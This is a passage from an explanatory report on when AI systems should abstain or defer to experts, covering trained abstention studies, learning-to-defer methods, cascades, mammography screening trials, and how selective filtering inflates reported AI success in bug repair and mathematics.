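Training the model to imitate bare labels destroyed most of its ability to solve the questions. As training went on, its choices on science questions matched the old labels more closely but its actual abilities less closely, so a researcher who checked only the old labels would have seen steady improvement.

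Reinforcement learning kept the solving ability of all six models close to its original level and usually gave the best choices, though imitation with reasons did better on science for the largest Qwen model (0.61 against 0.57). Reinforcement learning also needed a warm-up on questions where the model's choices varied, because untrained Qwen models chose to attempt nearly everything, which left few differences in reward to learn from. Qwen3-8B attempted 484 of 490 mathematics questions and scored 0.49 without the warm-up, but attempted 426 and scored 0.77 with it.

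Macro-F1 depends on both the ranking and the threshold, so the table alone can't show whether the ranking improved. The number of attempts can also be misleading. One imitation-trained model chose to attempt 82.4% of the mathematics questions and could solve 81.8%, but only 79.0% of its choices were right. It would have done slightly better by attempting every question, which would have been the right choice 81.8% of the time. The model trained by reinforcement learning chose correctly 87.8% of the time.

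Yang and colleagues also ran a check that holds the number of attempts fixed. The mathematics questions came from three sources, ranging from school exercises to competition problems. They shuffled each model's choices among questions from the same source, which kept its rate of declining for each source but broke the link to particular questions. For all six models, the real choices scored higher than the shuffled ones, by 3.4 to 9.6 points of macro-F1. The models had therefore learned something about individual questions, beyond how often to decline in each source.

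That gain is modest, though. Qwen3-4B's score rose by about 29 points in training, and shuffling lowered it by less than 10. At least two-thirds of the improvement came from declining at a suitable rate for each source, which mostly requires recognising a competition problem.

Some of the rest seems to be specific to the model. On 722 programming problems, the choices had a partial correlation of 0.22 to 0.32 with the model's own success rate after the researchers controlled for the success rate of OLMoE, an unrelated small model. When they controlled for the model's own success rate instead, the correlation with OLMoE's success rate was at most 0.09. A more similar model would have been a stricter control.

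None of the models in that programming test had practised choosing among programming problems. Qwen3-1.7B, trained on mathematics, scored 0.64, and Qwen3-4B, trained on science, scored 0.63. Each would have scored about 0.46 if it had declined the same number of problems at random, so the ability to choose transferred to programming. The threshold for attempting a problem was still too low, since Qwen3-4B chose to attempt 89% of the problems and could solve about 68%.

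Training on science transferred to mathematics better than the reverse. Models trained on science chose almost as well on mathematics (0.78) as models trained on mathematics (0.79). After training on mathematics, Qwen3-4B scored only 0.51 on science, compared with 0.64 after training on science.

### Trained abstention against a simple threshold

A trained system may also look better at declining because it has become better at answering. Zhang and colleagues separated these effects by comparing systems at equal coverage. If a trained model answers 73% of the questions, they rank the untrained model's answers by a confidence score and keep the top 73%. Any remaining difference in error rate must come from better answers or better choices about which to withhold.

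Let e be the untrained model's error rate when it answers everything, and c the coverage. Let A be the net number of wrong answers that training corrected, as a share of the answers given, and D the share of declined questions that the untrained model had got wrong. Then

selective risk = e/c − A − D(1 − c)/c.

At equal coverage, e and c are the same for both systems, so only A and D can differ. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B trained with TruthRL had a selective risk of 16.2%, against 22.1% for the untrained model with a threshold. The whole advantage came from answering better, not from better judgement about which questions to answer, since D was 86.2% for the trained model and 86.8% for the untrained model with the threshold.

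The averages over three models and three sets of factual questions tell the same story.

| System | D |
|---|---|
| TruthRL | 84.3% |
| Threshold on average token probability | 59.5% |
| Threshold on self-verification | 74.8% |
| Threshold on agreement among ten extra answers | 84.6% |

TruthRL's choices are informative, since random declining on TriviaQA would give Qwen2.5-7B a D of only about 40%. They also seem to be a large improvement over a weak confidence score, but they are no improvement over the best one. Training added about as much information to the model's replies as an owner could already get by asking the untrained model the same question ten more times. This may be useful, because the trained model needs only one reply, but it isn't evidence of a better ranking.

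A weakness of this analysis is that D measures the trained model's choices against the untrained model's errors. Training had changed what the model could answer, as in Yang and colleagues' study, so a proper check would require the trained model to attempt the questions it declined.

If the advantage comes from better answers, a developer could train for accuracy alone and add a threshold afterwards. Zhang and colleagues tried this with a probe on the model's activations. The table gives average selective risk at whatever coverage each trained system had. UCPO is a variant of TruthRL that adjusts the reward for declining during training.

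| Trained to decline | Selective risk | Untrained model with agreement threshold | Accuracy-trained model with probe threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 20.9% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 22.6% |
| TruthRL, r = 0 | 26.9% | 31.3% | 26.0% |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than a threshold on a model with no further training. The gap was much smaller for TruthRL. Across TruthRL's three reward settings, accuracy training with a probe had a lower risk than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, by 1.5 points on average. That advantage came from the reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, and TruthRL was slightly ahead on the other two models. Another benefit of the threshold is that an owner can change it at any time.

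Accuracy training often made a model's existing confidence signals less informative, especially for Llama-3.1-8B, although a probe fitted after training mostly avoided this loss. The study covers only short factual questions, and each model was trained and tested on the same set, so it doesn't show whether any of these gains would transfer. The thresholds also apply only to finished answers, so the system would have to do the work before an owner could use one.

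### Training a separate selector

The other October study, *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026), keeps the two jobs apart from the start. It used Qwen3-14B in two ways. In one, reinforcement learning taught the model to answer or decline. In the other, the model's answers stayed fixed, and whether to release each one was judged by a small separate selector trained on 8,000 answers to 2,000 TriviaQA questions.

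Each question came with a threshold t. A right answer scored 1 − t, a wrong answer scored −t, and declining scored 0. This scoring has the same effect as Kalai and colleagues' penalty. The table averages results at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, which the reinforcement learning had not used. The self-check is the self-verification score described earlier.

| System | Coverage, TriviaQA | Selective risk, TriviaQA | Score, TriviaQA | Score, Natural Questions |
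|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, threshold stated in the prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | −0.279 |
| Best of four reinforcement learning variants | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 | −0.023 |
| Self-check, uncalibrated | 71.0% | 35.7% | −0.075 | −0.229 |
| Self-check, calibrated | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | −0.031 |
| Trained selector, calibrated | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 | −0.012 |

Calibrating the self-check turned a loss on TriviaQA into a gain, but its discrimination between right and wrong answers stayed at 0.779. Rescaling kept the answers in the same order, so it changed only the threshold for answering. That change raised the score more than everything the selector added.

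The selector did improve the ranking, to a discrimination of 0.852. At a threshold of 0.65, it had almost the same coverage as the calibrated self-check (about 41% against 40%) but a lower selective risk (16.2% against 23.0%). In a further control, a formula that could only rescale the self-check gained nothing from the same training labels. The selector had therefore learned to recognise wrong answers that the original score missed.

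The evidence for reinforcement learning is weaker. Reinforcement learning made the model decline far more often and cut its error rate, so the model's choices were informative. But the best variant was close to the calibrated self-check in both coverage and risk, so there is no sign of a better ranking. Terven and colleagues compared design choices within reinforcement learning, such as whether to vary the penalty, and found no consistent gain. The differences changed direction between training runs, and with only three runs of each variant, the comparison could have missed a real benefit.

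The trained models' behaviour also changed little with the stated threshold. Raising it from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered the best variant's coverage by only 2 points. This is a problem for Kalai and colleagues' proposal, which relies on a model changing its behaviour when the announced penalty changes. A model would have to be trained to do this, and the reward in this experiment was designed to teach it.

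The selector was not trained on Natural Questions, but it still ranked answers there better than the self-check did, with a discrimination of 0.787 compared with 0.648. Its threshold did not carry over. At a threshold of 0.65, no more than 35% of the released answers should have been wrong, but 46% were, and declining every question would have scored higher.

Some of those errors came from the grader, which accepted only exact matches. A person reviewed a sample of 150 replies with help from ChatGPT and found that 40 the grader had marked wrong were right. Correcting them brought the selector's score on Natural Questions to −0.004, close to break-even, and left its advantage on TriviaQA almost unchanged. The researchers had set the threshold with 500 marked answers from TriviaQA and did not try resetting it with answers from Natural Questions. That would be the obvious next step for an owner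 whose selector still ranks well on a new kind of work.

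## When should a system pass a task to someone else?

A single confidence threshold makes sense when declining is worth the same on every task. This is usually not the case when a person or another model takes over the declined tasks, because whoever takes over will be better at some tasks than at others.

Suppose an AI system and a person share equal numbers of two kinds of task, X and Y.

| | Task X | Task Y |
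|---|---|---|
| AI's chance of being right | 90% | 60% |
| Person's chance of being right | 95% | 40% |

The AI is more confident on X, so under a rule based on its confidence, it would keep X and pass Y to the person. Together they would get (90 + 40) / 2 = 65% of the tasks right. If the AI passes X and keeps Y instead, they get (95 + 60) / 2 = 77.5%. The AI alone would get 75% and the person alone 67.5%, so the confidence rule does worse than letting either of them do everything. The AI's confidence is perfectly calibrated, but the rule doesn't account for how well the person does on each task.

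The choice depends on the difference between the person's accuracy and the AI's on each task. The person adds 5 points on X and loses 20 on Y. The same reasoning applies when the person is better at everything but has time for only half the tasks. If the person gets 99% of X and 70% of Y right, and the AI gets 95% and 40%, the person should do Y, where they add 30 points instead of 4. Economists call this comparative advantage.

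It also changes what an observer can learn from the choice. In the table, the AI that chooses best for the team is right on 60% of the tasks it keeps and would be right on 90% of the tasks it passes on. If it were made to attempt the tasks it passed on, its selection skill would look worse than random. A pass is therefore evidence that the system is weak at a task only if the system chooses by its own chance of success and not by comparing itself with someone else.

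### Learning to defer

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel proposed a way to train systems to make this comparison in *Predict Responsibly* (2017). Older methods charge a model the same penalty for every input it rejects. Learning to defer charges it for the mistakes the expert then makes. Let s be 1 if the system passes a task on and 0 if it keeps it, and let c be the cost of the expert's time, measured in mistakes. The loss on one task is

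(1 − s) × [system wrong] + s × ([expert wrong] + c),

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false.

If the system has probability p of being right and the expert has probability e, keeping the task costs 1 − p on average and passing it on costs 1 − e + c. The system should therefore pass the task on exactly when

e − c > p.

This is Chow's rule, except that the value of declining varies from task to task. If consulting the person is a tenth as bad as a mistake, c is 0.1, and the AI in the table should keep even X, because 0.95 − 0.1 is less than 0.9.

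The model learns how to answer and when to pass a task on together, so a small model that can't learn every kind of task well can concentrate on those where the expert is weak. In *Predict Responsibly*'s experiments, at every rate of deferral, models trained this way were more accurate than models trained with a flat penalty. With the flat penalty, the first 10% of cases the model passed on were not much better choices than the last 10%.

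Developers can't train on this loss directly. Training normally makes many small changes to a model's weights, each in the direction that lowers the loss. But a small change usually doesn't change any decision, so the loss stays the same whichever direction the weights move. Developers therefore use a surrogate loss, a smooth substitute that is easier to minimise.

The substitute has to lead to the right decisions, and Mozannar and Sontag gave the first one with a proof of this for tasks with many possible answers, in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020). They treat "defer" as one more possible answer. The model divides a total of 1 among all the options, and if q is the share an option receives, the loss is

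−log q(right answer) − [expert right] × log q(defer).

Each training example raises the share of the right answer and, if the expert got that example right, the share of "defer". With enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising this loss leads to the best rule. On X, the ideal shares are 0.9/1.95 = 0.46 for the AI's best answer and 0.95/1.95 = 0.49 for deferring, so the system defers. On Y they are 0.43 and 0.29, so it answers. The shares rank the options correctly but no longer equal the chances of being right.

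### Several experts, and little data about each

With several experts, the system should subtract each expert's cost from that expert's chance of being right, then compare the highest result with its own chance of being right. The usual surrogate adds a term for every expert who got the training example right. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) shows why this causes trouble. If the person in the example had nine identical colleagues, the best decision on X would not change, but the ideal share for the AI's best answer would fall from 0.46 to 0.09. Training examples that more experts had got right would also change the scores more strongly. Other researchers had already found that redundant experts can make a model learn its own task badly.

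One existing remedy rewards only one correct expert per example. But it lowers the scores of all the other correct experts, so a rarely needed specialist may end up with no work. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues instead give each expert a separate estimate that doesn't compete with the others. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, this did better than the usual surrogate in all 36 matched comparisons. The other tests also used small, standard datasets, so it's unclear how much the method would help with long or open-ended jobs.

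Joint training is often impractical with large language models because an owner usually can't retrain them. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) also cover a two-stage version, in which the models and people stay as they are and the system learns only where to send each task. They prove that, under certain assumptions, minimising their new surrogate losses finds a perfect rule if the system can represent one.

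All of these methods need records of how the expert performs on a broad sample of tasks, including tasks the AI would normally keep. Collecting these records means forcing the expert to attempt every task in the sample, which is expensive when the expert is a doctor. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen, 2025) describes a system that uses as few as 20 marked examples per expert. The system predicts from them where the expert would be right on thousands of other images, then trains on the predictions. Its performance quickly approached that of a system trained on complete records.

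We can probably learn little about people from that result, because the ten experts were simulated and their mistakes followed a simpler pattern than a radiologist's would. On the ten-class image sets, each expert was always right about eight classes and always wrong about the other two, so twenty examples, two from each class, are enough to identify its weaknesses completely.

The system may also be able to choose what information an expert gets. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that picks both an expert and a source of advice, such as retrieved documents, and pays a fee for each. An otherwise mediocre expert may be the best choice when given the documents.

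Training the two choices together can lead a system to pick the wrong expert. Suppose one expert has an expected cost of 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, while another has an expected cost of 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first expert without advice. But one natural surrogate loss in effect rates each expert by the geometric mean of the two costs, which is 0.30 for the first and 0.20 for the second. It therefore picks the second expert, because the first expert's rating includes the 0.90 cost of an option nobody would use. The paper proves that more data doesn't fix this problem, and it proposes a different loss that avoids it.

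### Asking for information instead of an answer

Letting only the AI or only the expert decide can also waste the other's information. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with four possible diagnoses. The AI has the patient's vital signs, which narrow the four down to two. The doctor knows the patient's history, which narrows them down to a different pair, with one diagnosis in common. Each of them alone is right half the time, and no rule that uses the vital signs to choose between them can do better. A model with both the vital signs and the history would always be right.

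They therefore propose that a system learn when to ask the expert for input. A second model then combines that input with the original data. If the owner can ask about only a fixed share of cases, the system should ask where it expects help to reduce loss the most. This is comparative advantage again, but now between the AI alone and the AI with help. In their experiments, asking did better than deferring when the expert could supply more than a bare answer.

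The method needs a model that has learned to use the expert's input, and for many jobs no such model exists. The AI can also help the person instead. In *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (Paat and Shen, 2025), the AI cuts the list of possible answers to a set that contains the right one with a chosen probability, then picks which people's answers to count. In simulations based on real people's image labels, this beat simpler ways of choosing people. But the simulations assume that people choose from the shorter list in a predictable way, and real people can react to an AI's suggestions less predictably.

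### Cascades

In a cascade, a small, cheap model handles each query first and passes the hard ones to a larger model. Mao, Mohri and Zhong's "experts" include such large models, which are accurate but expensive to run. If the small model costs S per query, the large one costs L, and the small one keeps a share k of the queries, the average cost per query is S + (1 − k)L. The cascade is cheaper than sending every query to the large model when S is less than kL.

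The Qwen-7B results described earlier give a rough idea of the gain in accuracy. On ARC-Challenge, the model was right on 60% of the questions overall, but on 88% of the half with the highest self-verification scores. It must therefore have been right on about 32% of the other half. Suppose, for illustration, that a larger model would get 96% of the first half right and 84% of the second.

| | Right answers | Queries sent to the larger model |
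|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 60% | None |
| Random half passed on | 75% | Half |
| Least confident half passed on | 86% | Half |
| Larger model alone | 90% | All |

If the small model and its self-check together cost a tenth as much as the larger model, the cascade costs 60% as much as using the larger model for every task and is four points less accurate. Passing on a random half of the tasks would cost about the same but be 15 points less accurate than the larger model.

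Confidence works much better here than in the X/Y example because the larger model is better at both halves, and its lead is largest where the small model is unsure (52 points, compared with 8). Confidence would work less well if many of the passed questions were too hard for both models. The owner would then pay twice for a wrong answer, so a good cascade needs to distinguish questions that are hard only for the small model from those that are hard for both.

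Some systems pass tasks to a weaker model for safety reasons, as Claude Fable 5 did with Claude Opus 4.8. Passing a task for this reason isn't evidence that the weaker model would do it better.

### Breast screening

The largest trials of this division of labour are in medicine. An early example is CoDoC, a system Google researchers published in 2023. It used past records to learn which of an AI's scores were more reliable than clinicians' judgments, and passed cases with other scores to a clinician. On past UK mammograms, it would have cut false alarms by 25% and clinicians' workload by 66% without missing more cancers. But these figures come from calculations on old records, in which clinicians had read the scans without an AI passing cases to them.

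In Germany, two radiologists normally read each mammogram independently. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 sites. The AI labelled a scan "normal" if it was confident that there was no cancer. It showed a warning if it was confident that a scan was suspicious but the radiologist called the scan normal. It gave no assessment of the rest. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues had proposed this approach in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (2022), after tests on past scans.

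After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when they used the AI and 5.7 when they did not, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). With the AI, they called back slightly fewer women for further tests, 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3. The warnings led to 204 diagnoses that the radiologists would otherwise have missed.

The adjustment matters a lot because PRAIM was not a randomised trial. Radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI software. Some used it for scans labelled normal and switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI software lacked a useful zoom function. The AI group therefore had easier scans and fewer cancers to find. Before adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0. Eisemann and colleagues tested their correction in several ways and got similar results, but a randomised trial would not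 have needed it. Much of the increase came from a very early form of cancer, some of which might never have caused harm.

In PRAIM, radiologists read every scan, including those the AI labelled normal, so the study provides a good check on the AI's choices. The AI labelled 262,055 scans normal, and radiologists found cancer in 45 of them, or 0.17 per 1,000. The rate among the other scans was 14.2 per 1,000, so the label carried a lot of information.

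It also shows that a person adds little on those scans. In the AI group, radiologists called back 1,905 women whose scans the AI had labelled normal, and 20 of them had cancer. Leaving these scans to the AI would have spared 1,885 women a false alarm and missed 20 cancers. Whether that is a good trade depends on how one weighs a missed cancer against 94 false alarms.

Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans the AI labelled normal. Radiologists would have read 57% fewer scans. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and 15% fewer women would have been called back.

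A newer trial in Spain tested this kind of division in practice. All 31,301 women had their scans assessed both by two radiologists, as usual, and by a system in which the AI alone cleared the low-risk scans. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the AI cleared about two-thirds of the scans and that detection rose by 15%. But the number of women called back also rose by nearly 15%, whereas the German calculation had predicted a fall of that size. The results don't contradict each other, because the two programmes used AI differently on the scans that radiologists did read. They show that a calculation made for one programme is a poor forecast for another.

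The best randomised evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of 105,934 women. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The AI therefore decided only which scans got a second reader. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that reading work fell by 44% and detected cancers rose by 29%.

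An AI can find more cancers and still miss as many important ones, so a better measure is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next appointment. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference, about 82 women compared with 93, could easily be chance. The trial formally concluded only that the AI-supported method was not meaningfully worse, although the AusDoc headline says that AI "cuts" interval cancers. That is still a good result because the method required 44% less reading.

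These trials support letting AI decide how much human attention a scan gets. The case for leaving scans unread by any human is weaker. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies from 2015 to 2025, concludes that researchers have not yet produced the evidence needed to replace radiologists. The Spanish trial has since added some evidence, but it is one trial in one country.

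A threshold may also need resetting at each new site. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that researchers had to recalibrate the thresholds of Google's mammography AI when they ran it on live cases at 12 British sites, because the scans differed too much from earlier ones.

### What people do with the tasks they receive

The rule e − c > p assumes that the expert's chance of being right is fixed for each task. But people may work differently when they know that an AI has passed them a case. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) tested this with photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti, most of which contain no animal. An AI sorted the photographs and passed about 1% of them to people. It was right on 97.8% of those it kept and would have been right on 57.7% of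 those it passed on.

They then asked 198 people to judge whether each of 80 passed photographs contained an animal. Some photographs came with a note that the AI had deferred, some with the AI's guess, some with both and some with neither. Every participant saw all four versions, each with different photographs.

People judging photographs were right 58.4% of the time with no information from the AI and 61.9% when told only that it had deferred. Bondi and colleagues suggest that hearing this made people expect a hard photograph and concentrate, but they didn't measure how long people spent. Seeing the AI's guess lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8% on average. Compared with no information, a correct guess raised accuracy by 5.1 points and a wrong one lowered it by 8.7.

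The size of that harm depends on the test, because the researchers chose photographs so that the AI's guess was right exactly half the time. If the two effects stayed the same, showing the guess would lower people's scores by 1.8 points in the test but by only about 0.7 points on the full set of passed photographs. It would help if the AI were right on more than 63% of the photographs it passed on. So the finding doesn't mean that people should never see an AI's guess, and Bondi and colleagues doubt that the specific results would hold for other tasks.

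People and AI tend to find the same cases hard. Without seeing the AI's guess, participants were right on 66.3% of the photographs the AI had classified correctly and on 50.5% of those it had got wrong, which is no better than chance. The volunteers who originally labelled the Serengeti photographs were right about 96% of the time overall. A developer who used that average to predict how people would do on the photographs the AI passed to them would greatly overestimate their accuracy.

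An AI's label may also affect how carefully people check a case. Among scans the AI labelled normal in PRAIM, radiologists found cancer in 0.13 per 1,000 in the AI group and 0.23 per 1,000 in the control group. Radiologists who saw the label may have missed cancers they would otherwise have found. But there were only 45 cancers in total, and the radiologists chose which scans to read with the AI, so the difference could have other causes.

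The effect of workload on accuracy is harder to establish. When an AI takes the easy cases, people have fewer cases, but a larger share of them are difficult. In PRAIM's AI group, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on a scan labelled normal and 67 seconds on any other. Removing the scans labelled normal would cut the number of scans by 59% but the reading time by only about 46%. Cancer would be more than twice as common among the remaining scans as among all scans.

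Reading fewer scans might make radiologists more accurate, or an unbroken run of difficult ones might tire them. The Swedish and Spanish trials don't show which happens, because they both reduced radiologists' work and gave them AI support. The Serengeti participants judged only 80 photographs in under half an hour, so that experiment doesn't show the effect of several hours of hard cases. If accuracy falls as the queue grows, the best rule depends on how many cases the system has already passed on. A busy expert has a lower e and a higher c, so the system should keep more cases than it would on a quiet day.

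A person who receives a case may not know the answer either and should be able to say so, but AI advice seems to make people less willing to. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people with access to AI advice almost stopped withholding judgement, even when the advice was wrong. Without a reward for accuracy, they became much more confident and much less accurate. Paying them for right answers made them consult the AI less and withhold judgement somewhat more, but this only partly reversed the effect. If an AI passes a case to a person because it is unsure, and the person then asks another AI, the person may return a confident answer without good grounds for it.

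## What can be learned from success on tasks that were picked?

When a system declines some tasks, its published results come only from the tasks it attempted. Suppose a system with a base skill of 20% gets 100 tasks. It attempts 60 and completes 18. A separate filter then withholds 30 of the 60 results, leaving 15 right and 15 wrong. The developer checks the remaining 30 and publishes 10 of the right ones. The success rate is 30% on the attempted tasks, 50% among the results that passed the filter, and 100% among the published results.

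All three figures are accurate and well above the base skill. By the covariance identity given earlier, the success rate on picked tasks exceeds base skill whenever picking and success are positively correlated, no matter who picks. But who picked matters a lot to a buyer. The 100% depended on filtering by the developer's staff, so a buyer who gets this system without that filter should expect 30% of its results to be right.

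### Two filters for bug repairs

Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *Abstain and Validate*, added two filters to an agent that repairs bugs in Google's code. Before the agent started, a small model (Gemini 2.0 Flash) read the bug report and predicted the probability that the agent would succeed. The system abstained if that probability was below 0.5. After the agent wrote a patch (a proposed change to the code), Gemini 2.5 Pro described what a correct fix should do and judged the patch against that description. A hidden test showed whether the patch worked.

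| Filters | Bugs left | Success rate of the remaining patches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 174 | 11% |
| Abstention | 39 | 21% |
| Abstention, then any patch judged correct | 33 | 29% |
| Abstention, then the top quarter of patches | 25 | 35% |
| Abstention, then the top tenth of patches | 12 | 53% |

The strictest validation without abstention raised the rate to 29%. Part of that increase came from ordinary build and test checks, which raised the rate from 11% to 14% before any model judged a patch.

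The agent tried each of the 174 bugs 20 times, including those the first filter would have skipped, so the filter's choices can be checked against results for every bug. The agent fixed 47 bugs at least once. The filter accepted 17 of these and rejected the other 30. Its choices were informative, since the agent could fix 45% of the bugs it accepted and 22% of those it rejected. Accepting the same number of bugs at random would have kept about ten fixable ones, and the filter achieved roughly a quarter of the possible improvement over random selection.

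Much of the filter's information may have come from the quality of the bug reports. The accepted reports averaged 1,239 characters, compared with 772 for the rejected ones, and contained more names from the code. An engineer could also see these differences. Since a different model picked the tasks, the result doesn't show whether the repair agent could recognise its own limits.

The 53% is the chance that a patch works if someone picks it at random from those that passed the filters. Those patches were the best-rated of 20 attempts per bug. Because only 12 bugs were left, the margin of error is nearly 30 points. At a 53% success rate, a developer who looked at one patch for each of the 12 bugs would find about six that worked. Without the filters, a developer who looked at one patch for each of the 174 bugs would find about 20 that worked and 154 that didn't. The filters are well worth having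 if reviewing a bad patch takes an hour, but much less attractive if the main concern is the computing time for 20 attempts.

People had also done some of the picking before the experiment started. All 174 bugs had a known fix and a test that reproduced the fault, so even the 11% is not the agent's success rate on everything that people report at Google. Cambronero and colleagues also tried the agent on 198 crashes that automatic tools had reported, without abstention because they assumed that such bugs suited it. Among the crash patches that passed the build and test checks, 38% were acceptable, compared with 14% for the bugs that people had reported. Strict validation raised the 38% to 62%. The two sets used different standards of success, but an engineer who saw only the crash results would probably greatly overestimate the agent's ability.

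### Six proofs and four blanks

All three kinds of picker also played a part in a well-known result in mathematics. First Proof is a set of ten research-level problems that mathematicians took from their own unpublished work and released in February 2026. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) gave all ten to two versions of Aletheia, Google DeepMind's agent for mathematical research. Both versions produced proofs for the same six problems and none for the other four.

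Aletheia did some of the picking itself. One part of the agent writes proofs and another checks them, and on some problems the agent reported finding no solution or ran out of time. Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model behind the agent, then reviewed each proof separately and rejected the second version's proof for the third problem. Finally, Feng and colleagues chose the better of the two proofs for each problem.

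| Proofs | Submitted | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 6 | 4 |
| Second version | 6 | 5 |
| Better of the two, as chosen by people | 6 | 6 |

The experts unanimously accepted five of the six chosen proofs, and five of seven experts accepted the sixth. Choosing between the versions at random would have given 4.5 correct proofs on average, so human selection accounts for part of the perfect score. The paper acknowledges that the choice drew on its writers' expertise, and describes human selection in general as offering a "potentially huge performance advantage" that has little to do with what the AI can do.

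The blanks were partly deliberate, a feature that Aletheia's makers call self-filtering. They consider reliability the main obstacle to wider use of AI in research mathematics. Because experts have little time to check proofs, the makers suspect that many mathematicians would accept fewer solutions if those solutions were more accurate.

OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that the company ran an internal model on all ten problems and shared its attempts. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that at least five were probably correct, and that experts rejected one in which OpenAI had been confident. Each version of Aletheia therefore solved about as many problems as OpenAI's model. But a mathematician who read everything would have had up to five faulty proofs to find in OpenAI's set, and one or two in either of Aletheia's. That supports the argument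 of Aletheia's makers, although the comparison is loose because OpenAI's run involved some human supervision.

Aletheia's judgement is harder to assess. If each version had picked six problems at random, they would have picked the same six only one time in 210, so the blanks weren't random. But two versions of one agent will tend to get stuck on the same problems, and an agent that runs out of time hasn't recognised that it can't solve a problem. Nobody made Aletheia write out its best attempt at the other four, so we don't know whether it withheld a good proof.

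The organisers had fixed the ten problems in advance, so a reader can ignore the filters and count correct answers out of ten. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, reports the result for the second set of problems this way, with the best system getting six or seven of the ten basically right. Retellings can still omit which problems went unanswered. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that both companies posted responses to all of the problems, but Aletheia left four blank.

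### From 700 open problems to 13 results

In December 2025, an earlier version of Aletheia tried all 700 problems still listed as open in a public database of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Nobody had therefore picked out promising ones. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports the results at each stage.

| Stage | Problems | Share of the 700 |
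|---|---|---|
| Tried | 700 | 100% |
| Passed Aletheia's own check | 212 | 30% |
| Clearly marked right or wrong by people | 200 | 29% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 9% |
| Correct and answered the intended question | 13 | 1.9% |
| Apparently new | 4 | 0.6% |

Of Aletheia's 63 correct solutions to open Erdős problems, 50 relied on a reading of the problem that Erdős hadn't meant, often one that made it trivial. A press release could still have truthfully announced all 63 as correct. Aletheia didn't have the database's list of definitions, so when a technical term had more than one accepted meaning, it often chose the wrong one. In other cases, the database or Erdős had left out a condition. A computer check of the proof wouldn't catch such mistakes, because it confirms only that the proof fits the statement as written.

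Nine of the 13 remaining problems already had solutions in the literature. Of the four solutions that seemed new, two were complete and two answered one part of a longer problem. The experts thought that none of the four would justify a research paper on its own. Nine solutions had once seemed new, but that number fell as people searched the literature more thoroughly. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in mathematics, still quotes an earlier count of five new solutions and eight old ones.

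Feng and colleagues published the failures on the advice of the mathematician Terence Tao. They argue that people who say AI is accelerating science usually present only the cases in which it worked. Those cases leave out the hours that experts spend checking wrong proofs and searching for earlier solutions. In this study, people marked 200 answers to find 13 good ones, about 15 answers for each good one, and searching the literature took longer than the marking.

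The figures can't show how well Aletheia's own check worked, because nobody marked the 488 answers it rejected. The check may have removed hundreds of bad answers and no good ones. If it had worked no better than chance, it would have rejected about 30 meaningfully correct answers.

Aletheia's two versions got 67% and 83% of their submitted proofs right on First Proof, while only 31.5% of the agent's graded Erdős answers were technically correct. The agent had improved in between, but the tasks had also changed. Each First Proof problem's author already knew a proof, while some of the Erdős problems may have no proof that anyone could find.

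### OpenAI's results in August and October

On August 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented a selection of ten results. A mathematics account on Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026), later passed on a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get them.

A correct proof is still correct if 490 other attempts failed. So the August release established that OpenAI's model could solve those ten problems, and that its best work had reached that level. But a mathematician couldn't use the release to decide whether to bring the model another problem, because the success rate depends on how many problems OpenAI tried. The rate was 100% if it tried ten, 2% if it tried 500, as rumoured, and 0.2% if it tried 5,000.

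OpenAI published statistics on attempted problems for the results it released on October 6, according to its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems and produced 722 papers in 372 groups of results. Counting each group as one success, the success rate is about 9%.

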